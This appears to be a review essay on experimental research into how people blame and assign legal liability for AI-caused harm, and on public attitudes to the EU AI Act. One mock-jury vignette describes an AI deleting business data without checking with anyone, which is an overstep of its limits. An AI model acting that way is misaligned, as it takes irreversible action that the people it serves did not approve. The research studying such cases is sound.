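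This explains the judgments of liability but not those of blame, which has little to do with compensation. The differences between the cases probably matter more. A judge who grants bail to someone who later reoffends may have done nothing wrong, whereas the medical and military stories described legal offences. If neither the judge nor the program seems to deserve much blame, the blame each receives can't differ much.

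The studies also differed in design. People in the bail study each judged both AI and humans, and may have tried to judge similar cases the same way, whereas people in the punishment study each judged only one kind of agent. The punishment study also had about 17 times as many participants as either bail experiment, but sample size can't explain a gap of one point on a four-point scale.

Other research is mixed. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines*, most studies find that people blame AI more than simpler machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans. But in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was human or a machine. They also found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If that holds outside the laboratory, it supports Lima and Cha's worry that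 companies could shift their blame onto an AI system.

### Who should pay

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in legal damages. They used 37 scenarios from *How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and colleagues that compares reactions to human and machine actions. Participants expected both users and developers to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely between scenarios, depending partly on how morally wrong the action seemed and whether it had a victim.

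In *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence*, Lima and Cha conclude that granting AI legal personhood may conflict with the policies people prefer, and that people expect developers to bear the largest share of liability in most cases. A rule that always charged the developer more would ignore cases where someone uses a sound product recklessly and may deserve to pay more than its maker.

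Under current law, too, a human or a company is expected to pay. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classifies AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties. When an object does harm, responsibility generally falls on a person, for example through product liability. In a civil case involving Air Canada, the ruling made the airline as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

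According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products released from 9 December 2026, it imposes strict liability, so victims don't have to prove negligence. No US state has a strict liability rule specifically for AI products. A 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision.

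### Where the machine's share of blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law doesn't allow an AI to be held at fault. They asked 199 US participants to act as jurors and judge two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

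(The "user" here is the person who types the instructions. The deploying company supplies the AI, so its position is closer to that of the developer in Lima's damages study.)

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. This was much more common in the stories about the manuscript and the deleted data, where the company had helped cause the harm, than in the other two. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone. Participants who blamed the AI were not noticeably more likely to think that everyday AI systems plan or have feelings. This resembles Lima's finding that people want to punish machines they regard as barely aware.

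The amount of the AI's fault that then moved to the victim or the user depends on the standard of comparison. Three participants each gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15% for the leaked manuscript. One moved the AI's entire share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another scaled everyone up in proportion, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and reduced the company to 30%.

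Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame towards the victim or user "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% showed leakage if the company was expected to take on the AI's whole share, and 27% did if that share was expected to be split among the remaining parties in proportion to the blame they already had. The higher figure depends on assuming that the AI's share belongs to the company, a moral and legal position that many participants may not have held. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI makes some people judge victims and users more harshly. But nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of these participants may simply have changed their minds.

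This is consistent with Lima's finding that people expect developers to pay more than users. His averages cover only those two groups, whereas Nguyen's jurors could also blame the victim, and in two of Nguyen's stories the company did not help cause the harm. But it suggests that people who blame a machine won't automatically blame the company behind it.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers taught participants how fault determines compensation and showed them the resulting sums. Some learned about joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Others learned about contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault at all gets nothing. Few participants changed their verdicts to avoid the effects of these rules. Across these and two milder versions, verdicts on the side that favoured the victim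 became 3.9 percentage points more common (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, the level at which it could owe the whole award, and justified the change by assuming something that was not in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Lima and colleagues had suggested it as a starting point in 2021, because their participants held everyone involved responsible. The rule would protect victims when blame moves from the AI to a user with no money, though it could be expensive for small AI companies. It would not help when blame moves only to the victim, because a victim's own fault reduces the award. Blame moved this way in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Those victims would gain more from a rule that treated the AI like an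 employee and added its share of the fault to the company's. To apply that rule, a court would first have to ask jurors how much they blamed the AI.

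## What changes people's judgments of algorithmic harm, and what they want regulated

In the bail study, people expected an AI program to justify its decisions. Many researchers and policymakers want the same, partly for accountability, since explanations should make it easier to trace a bad decision to the people who built or deployed the system. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations could instead hide the developer's role.

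### How an explanation could hide the developer

Some decision-making programs are too complex for a person to follow every step, so developers add a technique that explains each decision afterward. The explanation might include the factor that counted most, or what would have changed the result for a rejected borrower. Lima and colleagues focus on these after-the-fact explanations.

The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on when those reasons fall short of what others may expect of them. A program that states its reasons appears to have acted on them, so people may blame it if the reasons are bad. Psychology gives two more grounds for expecting such blame. People see an action as intentional when they can attribute beliefs and desires to the agent, and they blame intentional harm more. They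 also tend to overtrust systems that explain themselves, and they blame an agent more for a harm it seems capable of preventing.

Lima and colleagues also argue that an explanation telling a loan applicant what to change seems to give the applicant some control, and with it responsibility. But the control may be an illusion, since learning that you lack collateral does not help you get any. The developer also decides what the explanation contains, so a company that wanted to avoid blame could use it to draw attention to the program or the applicant. Lima and colleagues call this "agency laundering", a borrowed term.

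The company's motive is plausible, but the psychological steps are more speculative because the evidence for them comes mostly from studies of how people blame other humans, or of AI systems that did not explain themselves. A system can also give reasons without appearing to have reasons of its own. For example, people don't blame a bank's letter for refusing them a loan, even though the letter gives the reasons.

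Lima and colleagues recommend that developers first ask whether a system needs after-the-fact explanations, and prefer a program that people can follow directly. If the system does need them, developers should test the explanations on the people who will use it or be subject to it. The law should define everyone's responsibilities before deployment, because companies could present explanations as proof of good behaviour to avoid regulation. It might even require an explanation to state that the program has no intentions of its own. Most of this advice would be sensible even if the prediction about blame were wrong, since a simple program is easier to check.

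### Testing the argument

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested the prediction in three vignette experiments with US residents, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, whom an AI system had rejected for a job as a software developer. The second, with 406 people, was set in a hospital.

In the hospital story, Taylor goes to the emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, common symptoms of a heart attack. An AI system classifies her as non-critical. Some participants read no reason for this, some read that it was because she had no pre-existing conditions, and some read that it was because she is a woman. After Taylor waits eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies without proper care. Each participant read one of the six versions and rated, from 0 to 6, how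 much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (the hospital) deserved.

A real system would be very unlikely to give an explanation that revealed gender discrimination. The third experiment, with 538 people, therefore added stories about kidney failure and about a Black patient, because doctors may lawfully consider race in some decisions about kidney disease. Participants thought the lawful explanations based on race were about as unfair as the illegal ones based on gender.

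The table shows the size of each factor's effect on blame (partial eta squared).

| What varied | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, job story | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Explanation, heart-attack story | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Explanation, third experiment | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Harmless or fatal outcome, heart-attack story | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
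| Harmless or fatal outcome, third experiment | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

In the three experiments combined, an ordinary explanation had no detectable effect on how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame of the developer most, increased blame of the user somewhat, and left blame of the machine almost unchanged. Taylor's death mainly increased blame of the hospital.

The researchers suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer influences how the system reaches and explains its decisions, while a hospital chooses whether to rely on it for emergency patients. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not vary how much control each party had.

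These findings count against the 2022 argument. People directed their extra blame at the humans, especially the developer. If people blame an agent for acting on bad reasons, they should have put a lot of blame on a machine that dismisses a patient because she is a woman. The findings also count against the hope that explanations will make people hold humans responsible, because an ordinary explanation did not.

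Participants whose written comments stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the machine more without blaming the developer less. In Nguyen's mock-jury experiment, by contrast, the shares of fault had to add up to 100%, so any fault assigned to the AI left less for everyone else.

The experiments left part of the 2022 argument untested. They did not measure how much participants blamed Taylor, so they cannot show whether explanations shift responsibility onto the people affected by decisions. The explanations were also very simple, modelled on Facebook's notices about why a user is seeing an advertisement. A system that answered questions and defended its decision in conversation might seem much more like an agent with its own reasons.

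### Who blames the machine?

Since neither unfairness nor harm made much difference to how much people blamed the machine, the researchers looked at how participants had justified their ratings. They sorted the comments into four overlapping categories. Of the 993 participants with usable comments, 417 stressed the machine's part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame, 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine, 443 pointed to its programming, and 194 pointed to the way people used it.

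Together with the experimental conditions, these categories explained 43.8% of the variation in how much people blamed the machine, compared with 3.2% without the categories. People in the first category blamed the machine about as much as they blamed its developer and user, while those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. The researchers conclude that blame of a machine depends mainly on whether people think machines can be blamed at all.

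The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people wrote the comments to explain the same ratings that the comments are used to predict. Someone who gives the machine a high rating and then writes "the system is to blame" has given the same answer twice. The two are almost certain to correlate strongly, and that correlation can't show that a prior belief about machines caused the rating. The comments about programming are more informative, since "the system was just acting based on how it was programmed" gives a reason for the rating. People who made such comments blamed the machine about one point less, other things being equal, but they may have thought of the reason only after choosing the rating.

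In the third experiment, the researchers tried to vary one such belief directly by telling some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This was meant to make the machine seem more autonomous, but it barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether autonomy affects blame. A better test would be to ask people whether machines can deserve blame some time before they read about any harm, or to find a way to change that belief.

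### Discrimination with and without its history

The blame experiments presented discrimination as a single bad decision. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked whether people judge a biased program differently when they know the history behind it. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

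All 716 participants, who lived in the US, read about a company that uses an algorithm to score job applicants. An investigation finds that the algorithm scores Black applicants lower than similarly qualified White applicants. A randomly chosen half of the participants first read two paragraphs about past and present racial discrimination in American hiring. The researchers also varied what participants learned about the algorithm. Some read nothing about how it worked, some read that it learns from past human decisions, and some also read that it can therefore repeat human biases.

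Participants rated the algorithm from −3 to 3 on trust and on three aspects of fairness: its results, its procedure, and its respect for applicants. Every average was well below zero. Neither the history nor the explanation of how the algorithm learns had a detectable effect on the sample as a whole. But the history affected White participants differently from everyone else, as these averages show.

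| Rating | White, no history | White, history | Others, no history | Others, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair results | −1.32 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Fair procedure | −1.11 | −1.47 | −1.46 | −1.08 |
| Respect for applicants | −1.34 | −1.57 | −1.35 | −1.04 |
| Trust | −1.27 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.29 |

White participants who had read the history were more critical of the algorithm than those who had not, while other participants who had read it were less critical. This difference between the groups is statistically significant on all four ratings, but the changes within each group are less certain. Going by the paper's standard errors, the fall in White participants' ratings is clearly distinguishable from chance only for fair procedure, and the rise in other participants' trust is not distinguishable from chance.

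Lima and colleagues suggest that people from minority groups became more tolerant of an algorithm that discriminates against a minority because the history made human recruiters look worse, and the algorithm better by comparison. They cite earlier research in which reminding people that doctors can be biased increased support for medical algorithms. The history may have reminded White participants of injustice that others already had in mind. They probably learned nothing new from it, because it did not change how strongly people believed that hiring is unjust. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

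Only 127 of the 344 non-White participants were Black (123 were Asian), so most did not belong to the group that the algorithm treated unfairly. The researchers report that finer racial categories gave consistent results, but the effects are small, and repeating the study with many more Black participants would be worthwhile.

Participants also rated how much they blamed the algorithm, its developer and its user, but the main analysis does not include these ratings. The study's conclusions are therefore about fairness and trust, not about who should be held responsible for the discrimination.

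Explaining how algorithms learn made people more aware that algorithms can repeat human biases, but it did not change the sample's overall judgment of the biased algorithm. This matters for policy because the EU's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to notice when a system is unfair, and a short lesson on how the system works may not help them much. However, participants already knew that this algorithm was biased and thought badly of it, which left little room for their ratings to fall. An overseer has the harder job of spotting a bias that nobody has pointed out.

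A companion study, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), found that people of all political leanings approved of fair algorithms and condemned discriminatory ones, but disagreed about affirmative algorithms, which aim to make up for past disadvantage. Liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. The researchers trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. A regulator could therefore expect broad support for a rule against algorithmic discrimination, but not for one requiring algorithms to correct past injustice.

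### Do citizens agree with the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans systems whose risk it considers unacceptable, such as those that infer students' emotions in class. High-risk systems, such as those that grade exams or decide promotions, must meet requirements including accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For minimal-risk systems, such as those that summarise books, most of these requirements are voluntary.

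*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) compared these categories with the views of 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Authors with legal training classified 48 AI systems under the Act as minimal-risk (12), high-risk (26) or banned (10). Each participant rated four randomly chosen systems on the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, including health, equality, democracy and the environment. The scale ran from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). Participants then said whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

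The public's risk ratings follow roughly the same order as the Act's categories. People thought banned systems posed more risk than minimal-risk ones to all of the 13 rights and values except intellectual property. But the differences were small, with the largest being 0.67 points for the right to liberty. People distinguished banned systems from high-risk ones only on liberty, democracy and freedom of expression.

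Lima and colleagues reason that if people had judged as the Act does, they would have scored banned systems around 6 and minimal-risk ones between 0 and 2. This test is too strict, because a system can deserve a ban for severely threatening a single right. A system that reads students' emotions, for example, could deserve one even if nobody thinks it endangers the environment.

But people gave even minimal-risk systems, such as film recommenders and email assistants, an average of more than 2 points out of 6 for the risk to a fair trial. They may have been expressing a general unease about AI, or have found 13 legal concepts hard to tell apart, as the researchers acknowledge.

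Opinions about regulation varied even less between the categories. The percentages below follow from the paper's statistical model.

| Category under the Act | Ban | Regulate without a ban | Leave unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Unacceptable risk | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

Most people agreed with the Act that high-risk systems need rules. But they also wanted rules for systems the Act largely leaves alone, and did not want to ban the ones it prohibits. Even for the least popular systems, only about a quarter of participants favoured a ban. These included one that would alter a person's face in a political advertisement to influence voters, and one that would infer people's political views from their appearance and behaviour. Answers were similar in all four countries.

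Participants rated ten of the Act's requirements as at least moderately important whatever the system's category, and the researchers conclude that the public might prefer minimum standards for all AI systems to the Act's separate tiers. The EU's data protection law already works this way, since it applies to all processing of personal data and adjusts its requirements to the risk. An earlier public consultation also supports the researchers' conclusion, as only 39% of the citizens who responded agreed with limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses.

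I doubt that support for regulation is as uniform as it looks, because of how the question was worded. "Regulated in some way" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, and as the middle option it may have attracted people without a firm view. Someone who wanted a label on a film recommender would have given the same answer as someone who wanted strict limits on police software. To find out whether people really reject the Act's tiers, researchers would have to ask about specific rules and mention their drawbacks.

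The low support for bans may also reflect how the survey described the banned systems. For example, the Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The survey left out the harm so as not to push participants towards a ban, and instead described a system that infers someone's income to show them targeted political advertisements. That choice was fair, but it meant participants judged something milder than what the law forbids.

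Other research suggests that views on bans depend on trust as well as on the system. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* found that Germans who trusted the police or AI were less inclined to ban systems that recognise people at a distance. In a representative survey on the Act's safeguards, University of Graz researchers found that extra protections hardly reassured people who saw AI as particularly risky.

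EU policy has moved towards lighter regulation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Act had to be simplified. The Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given people legal rights against harmful AI. In November 2025 it proposed a Digital Omnibus to simplify how the Act is put into practice, while keeping the Act's risk categories.

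Lima complained in 2022 that the draft Act did not settle who is liable when AI does harm and relied heavily on developers to assess themselves. The loss of the directive bears on that complaint, and the final Act still lets companies judge whether some systems on its high-risk list pose a significant risk. The new Product Liability Directive will help people injured by defective software, but a rejected job applicant like Taylor may not have suffered the kind of injury that product liability usually covers.
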